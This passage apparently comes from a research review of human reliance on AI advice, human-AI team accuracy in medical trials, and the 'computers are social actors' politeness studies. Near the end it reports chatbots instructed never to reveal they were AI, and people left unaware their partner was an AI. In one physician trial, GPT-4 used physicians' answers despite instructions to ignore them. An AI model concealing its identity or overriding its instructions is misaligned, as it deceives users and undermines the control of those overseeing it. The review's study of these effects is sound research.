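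Physicians reasonably used the citations as a guide. In the cases just described, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed supportive (121 of 144) and 67% of the time when none did (50 of 75). But once a citation seemed supportive, physicians were not good at telling right advice from wrong. They gave up their own answer in 77% of cases when CORA was right and 65% when it was wrong. When no citation seemed supportive, the figures were 34% and 8%.

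Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians did not defer indiscriminately. If they had, they would have adopted nearly all of CORA's right answers and kept almost none of their own right answers when CORA was wrong. The physicians kept 65% of those answers, which rules out blanket deference but not automation bias, because people with automation bias can still reject some wrong advice. The students in Skitka's study rejected 35% of the aid's wrong directives, about the same as the share of right answers that the physicians kept when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer.

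The 34.8% is based on only 23 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The experiment also does not prove that apparent support caused physicians to defer to CORA, because the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

It is also unclear what caused the gain in accuracy, because no group saw CORA's answers without citations or answered the questions twice without help. Physicians probably changed some answers just because they reconsidered them, since CORA had agreed with six of the 23 correct answers they abandoned.

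The experiment required physicians to assess each citation before deciding, which nobody makes them do in ordinary practice. That requirement was itself a safeguard, so the 92% may overstate how reliably physicians who skim the sources would reject unsupported answers.

The two experiments are compatible. Sources protect people who can see that the evidence does not back the answer, as happened with Theta's links and the citations that physicians judged unsupportive. They offer much less protection when a passage covers the right disease or drug but does not establish the claim. To separate these effects, Chanda and colleagues suggest presenting both right and wrong answers with supporting passages, passages that only match the topic, contradicting passages, and no passages.

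### Expressing doubt

Some earlier studies found that displaying a decision aid's confidence as a percentage helped people decide when to trust it. A language model can also express doubt in words, but it has to do so at the right times. In early 2024, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues) reported that publicly available models seldom expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

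In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some participants, half these answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

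| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's overall accuracy improved by about nine percentage points, with no visible drop on the questions the AI got right. Impersonal wording had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But even with first-person doubt, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

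The researchers placed the doubtful phrases at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. The phrases worked by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. Someone who looks up a doubtful answer can still find that it was right, which may be why the extra caution did so little harm. Doubt should help more if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, and Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities contain some of the information needed to identify those answers.

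Developers may hesitate to add such phrases, because participants in *I'm Not Sure, But…* were less willing to use the system that expressed first-person doubt. On a five-point scale, their intention to trust it averaged 2.91, compared with 3.25 for the system that expressed no doubt.

Labels appear to have less effect than words. In the largest of these experiments, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers had a confidence label or percentage, some had source icons and some had neither. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and that of answers marked low-confidence at 3.62. This gap is small, but although the labels were arbitrary, it is about as large as the gap between people's ratings of right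 and wrong answers.

The differences between indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, but this matters little because a confidence label has no further use at that point. A more serious limitation is that Warren and colleagues asked participants for opinions and did not measure whether they would act on the answer.

People also interpret "confidence" differently. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of medical questions, several participants complained that they could not tell where the certainty figures came from.

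### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing measures interrupt people before they can accept advice automatically. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to click a button to see its suggestion, some had to decide first and could then change their answer, and some had to wait 30 seconds. The measures were meant to get people to start forming their own view, so that they would examine the AI's reasons more closely.

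When the AI suggested a wrong ingredient, people with one of these measures chose it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and explanation straight away. Yet the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often overall (57% and 56%), so the group with the measures must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that this group was right in about 67% of those cases, compared with 72% for the other group.

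The benefit on wrong suggestions was also concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Consistent with that pattern, the later *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who did not enjoy such thinking.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested related measures with a language model. In their study, 400 people answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The LSAT advice was right half the time. One group saw the advice unaltered, a second saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, and a third saw it with red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group saw GPT-4o's reasoning without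 its conclusion and had to work out the answer themselves.

The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. As before, only a sum above 1 suggests that people could tell right advice from wrong.

| Form of the advice | Share of right advice accepted | Share of wrong advice rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| With a disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.27 |
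| With uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Without the conclusion | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.21 |

Highlighting made people significantly more likely to reject wrong advice, and so did leaving out the conclusion. Both also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, although these effects were not significant. This drawback was clearer in the bean task. When GPT-4o left out the last step of its calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%.

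On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. It had no such effect in the bean task. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this kind and only this one was significant, so it could be a chance result. They expect people to learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer over time.

Everyone in this experiment decided before seeing the advice, as the physicians using CORA did. People who saw the unaltered LSAT advice still accepted 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer, so deciding first falls far short of fully protecting them. But neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so they can't show how much deciding first helps with a language model.

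Forcing may work better when it directs attention to something specific. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A remedy called "Assumptions" reduced over-reliance the most without adding mental effort. Participants thought another remedy, "WhatIf", was more helpful, so people's preferences may be a poor guide to which remedy works.

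### Letting people adjust the advice

Dietvorst and colleagues proposed a remedy for the opposite problem, in which people reject an algorithm that outperforms them. In three studies, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and performed better as a result.

Letting people adjust a model's predictions still makes them more willing to use it in the period of language models, at least for forecasting software. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the experiment with 180 people and reports that 73.9% chose the model when they could adjust its predictions, compared with 51.1% when they could not. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference. In a conference poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, Kilburn and Jackson (2025)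 found that making decision aids customisable did not significantly increase trust in them. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because people may use a tool they can correct without trusting it more.

Letting people change an aid's output is hard to apply as a remedy to assistants because users can already edit, ignore or ask for changes to whatever an assistant writes. This freedom may make them more willing to use the assistant, but it does not guarantee that they will correct its mistakes. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who wrote with an AI described adapting its drafts to their own voice and generally felt in control, but their finished texts stayed close to what the AI had written. Researchers could test the remedy by letting some people edit an assistant's forecasts while others had to accept or reject them whole, then measuring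 how often people used the forecasts and how many errors they corrected.

### Which remedies are worth keeping

Explanations still make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones. The benefit they showed in maze tasks mostly disappears when an assistant explains its answer in prose, unless the text contains an error that the reader can see. Providing accurate sources and having the assistant express doubt in the first person have worked best so far, but both depend on people being able and willing to check. Letting people adjust forecasts still reduces their aversion to forecasting models, but nobody has shown a similar effect for assistants. Highlighting uncertain words and withholding the conclusion mainly replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

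Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. In the LSAT task, highlighting led people to accept 14 percentage points less of the right advice and to reject 18 points more of the wrong advice. If both kinds of error are equally bad, highlighting does more harm than good when the advice is right in more than about 56% of disagreements. The threshold for withholding the conclusion is about 70%. These thresholds are rough and probably too high, because rejecting wrong advice does not help someone whose own answer was also wrong.

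In the cases where exactly one of CORA and the physician was right, it was CORA 78% of the time, which is above both thresholds. More accurate models will make these remedies harder to justify, except where following wrong advice does much more damage than ignoring right advice, as it might when the advice is about the dose of a dangerous drug.

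## Do a person and an AI together still do worse than the better of the two?

People who judge an AI's advice fairly well can still end up less accurate than the AI alone. In experiments published up to mid-2023, help from an AI made people better on average, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In trials with physicians and GPT-4, this shortfall has shrunk from about 16 percentage points to a few, but none of these trials has shown physicians using the model doing better than the model alone. The shortfall is also becoming harder to interpret, because a person who is much less accurate than an AI may have little to add.

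### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and how well they did together. The 370 resulting comparisons use Hedges' g, the effect size d corrected for small samples.

People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The 0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias towards studies in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for the 0.23.

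Results varied widely around these averages, and much depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was.

The type of task also mattered. The pair fell short of the better of the two by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, but beat it by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and is not significantly above zero, although it differs significantly from the first.

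The result for creative tasks may be encouraging for language model assistants, which people use for a great deal of open-ended work, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that experiments with generative AI seldom report how well the AI does alone. The consultants' experiment, for example, compared people with and without GPT-4, so it can show that GPT-4 helped the consultants but not that the consultants improved on GPT-4.

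Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues. The AI was 73% accurate on both, and the participants came from the same pool. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They were 81% accurate at classifying birds alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

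### What the person has to get right

Suppose a person is right on 70 of 100 cases and an AI is right on 85. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cases divide roughly like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 25 | 5 |

If the person always ends up with one of the two original answers, the pair gets the first 60 cases right and the last five wrong. Its score therefore depends on the 35 cases where only one of them is right:

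pair's score = 60 + 25 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance

Someone who always defers to the AI scores 85, someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement scores 77.5, and someone who judges every disagreement correctly scores 95. To beat the AI, the person must overrule more wrong answers than right ones, which means picking the right answer in more than 25 of the 35 disagreements, or 71%.

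Being able to tell right advice from wrong is therefore not enough to outperform the AI. The dermatology physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues could do this, but their relative AI reliance (0.64) and relative self-reliance (0.65) would give a score of only 82.5 in the example, below the AI's 85. In the experiment itself, they were right in 82.6% of the decisions with CORA's help, while the counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5%. Accepting every answer it gave would therefore have raised their accuracy by about five points.

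The potential gain also depends on how much the two sets of mistakes overlap. Suppose the person scores 70 and the AI 85, as before, and the person always chooses the right answer when either of them has it. The pair would score 100 if the person knew the answer to all 15 cases that the AI gets wrong, but only 85 if the person knew none of them.

Assuming that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, people in Cabrera's bird task picked the right answer in about 86% of their disagreements with the AI, and they needed 61% to do better than either one alone. In the review task, they picked the right answer in about 60% and needed 69%. So people judged disagreements better in the bird task, as Vaccaro and colleagues suspected, but they also needed a lower percentage there because their own accuracy was closer to the AI's.

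### Three trials with physicians

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose difficult cases. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Other physicians marked the answers blind, using much the same scheme as in Qazi's trial.

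The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, but this was based on only three runs through the cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over physicians working without it was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

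GPT-4 "alone" also had human help, because the researchers had refined a prompt for it in advance and gave it each full case. The physicians had to write their own prompts, and 8 of the 50 had never used a language model. Poor prompting could therefore explain part of the gap. Physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed good suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

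A second trial by Goh's group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), examined decisions about treatment and testing, which often have no single right answer. The researchers gave 92 physicians five cases and revealed the information in stages, as it might emerge in practice. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

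Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. Adjusting for time barely reduced their advantage, but adjusting for the length of their answers reduced it to 3.7 points. Length mattered because the marking scheme rewarded good suggestions and did not penalise bad ones, which may have favoured anyone with a fluent assistant. A separate assessment found little difference in how harmful the two groups' answers might have been.

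Both trials used GPT-4 and overlapped in time, so a better model cannot explain why physicians benefited in only one. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the tasks, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians used the model could be responsible.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six diagnostic cases and marking scheme from the first trial. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its conclusions with the physician's, list where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Physicians pasted in the full case, which removed much of the need for skilful prompting. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first.

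| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh's group, treatment (averages) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (averages) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first (averages) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

Both ways of working improved physicians' scores, and neither differed significantly from the other or from the AI alone. Everett and colleagues credit the new design rather than a better model, because GPT-4 alone did about as well as it had in the first trial. That is plausible, but they had no group using ordinary ChatGPT to confirm it. Their physicians were also more experienced with generative AI. About 39% used it every week, compared with 16% in the first trial.

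The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's analysis, so some of their improvement could be due to taking a second look. After they saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Another problem with letting the physician answer first was that the AI sometimes used the physician's answers to form its own, although Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. An AI that repeats a physician's ideas is more likely to repeat the physician's mistakes, which leaves fewer cases where one can correct the other.

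In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, members of the public with a language model's help also did worse than the model alone. The study had 1,298 people assess ten medical scenarios, and only some of them had a model's help.

Two meta-analyses from 2026 support the older finding that people do better with an AI's help than alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, report that clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The effects varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias. These comparisons do not show whether the pair also beats the model alone, because they measure the pair against clinicians alone.

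### Who gains, and whether people can learn to

If beating an AI depends on judging disagreements well, people who know how reliable their own judgment is should benefit more from its help. Caplin and colleagues found support for this in an experiment where online participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Less accurate participants gained more from AI. Among people of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more.

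In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), a co-author of the earlier study, looked for the same pattern in data from 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without an image-reading AI. Their accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. A radiologist one standard deviation more accurate than average gained 0.69 points less, and one whose confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation better than average gained 0.49 points more.

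The direction matches the earlier result, but the finding about confidence depends on the measure used. Martin's main measure compares a radiologist's overall confidence with their overall accuracy. Someone who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time gets a perfect score, even if they are most confident in the cases they get wrong. A stricter measure compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, which is closer to what people need to resolve a disagreement. With that measure, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

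Both studies also measure how much people improve with the AI compared with working alone. A weak radiologist can improve a great deal and still do worse than the AI. Neither study used a language model, so their results are only a prediction about how people will work with language model assistants.

The same radiologists gave the AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but in the original analysis its help did not improve their performance on average. It helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain.

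People might get better at judging disagreements with an AI if they found out afterwards who had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that only ten had told any participants the right answers as they went along. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when to rely on the AI.

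When the AI explained its advice but participants never learned the right answers, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. When participants got both explanations and feedback on the right answers, the pair did better by 0.30, but the 95% credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues caution that none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

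If feedback explains the difference, the older average may understate how well people do when they use an AI for one task and see the results. It may be about right for much everyday use of assistants, where people rarely find out whether an answer was correct.

### When the AI is far ahead

Newer AI systems outperform doctors by more than GPT-4 did. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed both doctors and GPT-4 at diagnosing patients and managing their care. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

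On 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI system MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Doctors were right 22% of the time unaided and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to the Korean news report *Better than a Doctor* (Park, 2026). On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The doctors were generalists, but hospitals normally send the hardest cases to specialists or a team.

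None of these figures is for doctors working with MAI-DxO, but the earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of what those doctors would have to do. The table again assumes that the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to MAI-DxO's.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Cases per 100 where only the person is right | AI's share of cases where only one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 70% | 85% | 10.5 | 71% |
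| Same person, better AI | 70% | 95% | 3.5 | 89% |
| Emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 9.4 | 82% |
| Journal cases | 36% | 83% | 6.1 | 90% |

To beat MAI-DxO on the journal cases, a doctor would have to pick the right answer in more than 90% of these disagreements. Even perfect judgment would add only about six points to the system's 83%. That gain may be smaller, because cases that are hard for the AI are probably hard for doctors too.

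If the doctors handled disagreements as well as the dermatology physicians did, they would correct about four of the AI's mistakes in every 100 cases but reject 19 of its right answers. They would score about 68%, nearly double their score alone but 15 points below the AI's. Most of what they lost would come from rejecting good advice, which is a failure of collaboration. A separate problem is that they could correct only six of the AI's mistakes, however well they used its advice.

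By this standard, the first physician trial looks like a failure of collaboration. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone, so they would probably have done better by submitting its answers, at least if they had used the researchers' prompt. In the other two trials, physicians using the AI scored close to the AI alone. They may have had little to add, or they may have corrected some of its mistakes and rejected about as many of its good suggestions. Average scores don't show which happened. To find out, researchers would need to record the physician's and the AI's independent answers to every case, as well as the physician's final answer. They could then count how often each was right when the other was wrong, and how often the physician settled on the right answer in those cases.

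*Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports that language models improved residents' diagnoses, and that the residents' pooled lists of possible diagnoses also improved the models' answers. This is some evidence that physicians still had something to contribute. However, a pooled list contains more ideas than one physician would have, so the result does not show that a single resident could improve a model's answers.

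Dividing the work could also reduce the number of good answers that people reject. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the radiologist experiment, proposed that the AI read the X-rays on which its confidence is high and leave the rest to radiologists, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. In Vaccaro's meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In those three, the combination averaged 0.22 above the better of the two alone, but with so few experiments the result was not statistically significant.

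Vaccaro and colleagues note that even when the AI is more accurate on average, it may be worth including a person who prevents rare but very harmful errors. For example, a physician might stop one dangerous prescription but make three incorrect but harmless changes to other treatment plans. The pair would then be less accurate than the AI alone, but patients would be safer.

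## Do people still treat computers by the rules they use for people?

People's responses to a machine depend on more than its accuracy. In experiments from the 1990s, people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and cooperated with them as teammates. A researcher who repeated the politeness experiment on a desktop computer in 2022 did not find the effect. People do respond socially to language models, but they seem to be less polite to them than to other people. Most of the evidence doesn't show whether these social responses are unthinking habits or deliberate choices.

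### The politeness experiment

Someone who asks "How did I do?" usually gets a kinder answer than a third party who asks the same question. In 1994, Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber reported that people extend this courtesy to computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure step by step. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".)

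Participants sat at a desktop computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, they rated how much they already knew about it. They believed that the computer was choosing facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same 20. They then took a multiple-choice test, and the computer told all of them that they had got eight of the 12 questions right. It also praised its own teaching, saying for example that it had supplied very useful facts and had therefore performed extremely well, so the polite answer was clearly to agree.

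Finally, participants rated the tutoring and scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "friendly". Some did so on the computer that had taught them, and others on an identical computer in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Answers also varied less on the same computer, which the researchers took as a further sign of politeness, because honest opinions tend to differ more than polite ones.

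The researchers had removed almost everything that might make the computer seem human. It had no face or voice, and it referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I". *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) took up a rival explanation, that people respond to an unseen programmer and not to the machine. The design also counts against this explanation, because the same people had presumably programmed both computers, so politeness towards the programmers should have raised both ratings equally.

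### Stereotypes and teams

Nass, Moon and Green (1997), in *Are Machines Gender Neutral?*, tested whether a voice alone could evoke gender stereotypes. Their 40 participants used computers whose voice was the only hint of gender, and showed all three stereotypes the researchers looked for.

The evidence on team loyalty is more mixed. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked 12 items by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer and ranked the items again. The software calculated the computer's ranking from the student's first answers, so that the two rankings differed by the same amount for every student.

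The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. Those who shared the computer's evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought its information was better and friendlier, and moved their rankings closer to the computer's (d of about 0.9, calculated from the reported statistics). Separately, the researchers told some students that they and the computer were both on the "blue team", but this had no significant effect on anything they measured.

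Such labels had worked in earlier research on human teams, where people were more influenced by supposed teammates after putting on a badge with the team's name. So even in 1996, not every social rule carried over to computers. The effect of shared evaluation may also have been only partly social, since a student whose result depends on the computer has a practical reason to pay attention to it.

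### Why denials counted as support

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, used evolution to explain people's social responses to computers. For most of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people came to respond to social behaviour automatically. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) described the responses as mindless, meaning that people apply well-practised social habits without considering whether they fit.

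Participants did not think this account described them. They were experienced computer users, many of whom could program, and they did not think it reasonable to treat a computer as a person. Reeves and Nass took this as support for their theory. A mistaken belief that the computer had feelings could have explained the participants' politeness, but they expressed no such belief and still gave kinder ratings, so something other than belief had to be responsible.

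The argument rules out a belief that participants knew they held and were willing to admit. It does not show that the cause was an automatic social habit, because people can be wrong about their own behaviour for many reasons. It also means that nobody can test the theory by asking people about it, as Reeves and Nass acknowledged. The evidence therefore has to come entirely from what people do, which in the politeness experiment was a comparison of two groups of ten students.

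### The repeat in 2022

Reeves and Nass claimed that the effect applied to everyone, regardless of age or knowledge. If so, it should still have been there 30 years later. Heyselaar recruited 132 people with an average age of 23 through Radboud University in the Netherlands and followed the original scripts on a modern desktop computer.

| | Original experiment | Heyselaar |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated on the same computer | 10 | 74 |
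| People who rated on a different computer | 10 | 58 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of answers, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of answers, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Neither the ratings nor their spread differed significantly between Heyselaar's two groups. For the ratings, d was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.3. The original result corresponds to a d of about 1.6. The replication is therefore compatible with a slight politeness effect, but not with one near the original size.

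Heyselaar attributes the effect's disappearance to familiarity. In the early 1990s, even people who used a computer every day mostly wrote documents and email on it, so a machine that taught them and praised itself was new to them. Heyselaar points out that later studies found social responses to technology that was new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005, and found none to robots in 2021. But deciding which technologies count as new after seeing the results makes the pattern less convincing. Heyselaar also cites experiments that found social responses to smartphones in 2018 and 2019, when smartphones were no longer new.

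The original finding may also have been unreliable. With ten people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if the effect size, d, is above about 0.9. An experiment of that size would either miss a small true effect or greatly exaggerate it. This criticism applies less to the wider research programme, because Reeves and Nass drew on 35 studies of many different social responses, and Heyselaar repeated only one.

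A modern version of the gender experiment also produced a different result from the original. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, Jones and Zellou used an app and commercially available synthetic voices, and found that the tutor's accent affected how people responded to it but its gender did not. People may have stopped applying gender stereotypes to machines, or they may have become less inclined to apply them to anyone. In the second case, they could still be treating computers by the rules they use for people, but those rules would have changed.

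Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, propose that a plain desktop no longer offers enough social cues. The original computer offered hardly any, so this can only be true if people now need more cues than they did in 1994, most obviously because computers have become more familiar. The cue explanation therefore overlaps with the novelty explanation, but they lead to different predictions about language models. Social responses should fade as people get used to assistants if they depend on novelty, but should last if they depend on cues, because an assistant's fluent conversation remains a strong cue.

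Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers are connected. The averages fit this idea, because both groups gave about the same rating as the students who had been polite in 1994. They would fit equally well if Heyselaar's participants liked the tutor more. The original experiment had a third group who answered on paper. Including such a group could have helped settle the question, but Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for other reasons.

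### Social responses to language models

The politeness experiment compared one computer with another, so it could show that people apply a social rule to computers but not that they treat computers as well as they treat people. Studies that compare a computer with a person have often found a difference. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) reported that people tried harder to impress or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people showed less consideration towards robots than towards humans in a task designed to measure it.

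Politeness towards language models shows a similar gap. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lazebnik and colleagues in which people became less polite to AI during an interaction, and faster than they would with another person. It also cites earlier work in which people softened their wording for human partners but were more direct with an AI. The decline is consistent with people starting out polite from habit and stopping once they notice that being polite makes no difference. The experiments of the 1990s were less likely to detect such a change because they were typically single sessions with a computer that followed fixed rules, as Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) note in *The User-In-Context Framework*.

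People also have a reason to be polite to a language model that they never had with a desktop tutor. According to *Talking Past the Machine*, rude prompts can make a model's answers worse. Someone who types "please" may be following a habit but may also be trying to get a better answer.

Researchers have also tested the social rule that people tend to like those who resemble them. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026), participants chatted with two versions of GPT-4 or its successor GPT-4.1. In the first experiment, one version imitated an anxious person and the other a calm one. In the second, one was outgoing and the other reserved. People felt closer to a model that shared their traits. But the researchers had told the model to write like a friend and never reveal its identity, so these chats differed from ordinary use of an assistant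 that is open about being one. The evidence for the rule is also mixed. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that people prefer machines with similar personalities and evidence that they prefer machines with complementary ones, and a theory that can accommodate both results is hard to refute.

Dregger and colleagues ran three experiments with 395 people, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a mock-up. People were less satisfied with a chatbot that made aggressive jokes, and felt less as if they were dealing with a social partner. They might react similarly to an insulting colleague, but they might also dislike insulting text wherever they read it. Citing Xue and colleagues (2026), Dregger and colleagues conclude that the core assumption of the 1990s research remains valid, except possibly for desktop computers. Their own experiments support a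 weaker claim, that a chatbot's manner affects how people experience it.

Experiments on self-disclosure can be misleading if participants don't know they are talking to a machine. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes one in which people had either small talk or an emotional conversation without being told that their partner might be an AI. After emotional conversations, they felt closer to the AI than other participants did to a human partner, apparently because the AI disclosed more about itself. This shows that a language model can produce conversation that brings people closer, but not that people apply the rules of friendship to computers, because these participants didn't know they were talking to one.

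### Habit or belief

In the 1990s, researchers could assume that hardly anyone thought a desktop computer had feelings, but they can no longer assume this about language models. Rubo and Neumann (2025) note in a critical review that people typically don't credit artificial agents with a mind in the human sense. But *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* (2026) cites evidence that users presume these agents are conscious to some degree, and reports that brain responses to feedback differ when people presume that the AI giving it is conscious. If that belief changes how people respond, at least part of the response is not the mindless kind that Nass and Moon described.

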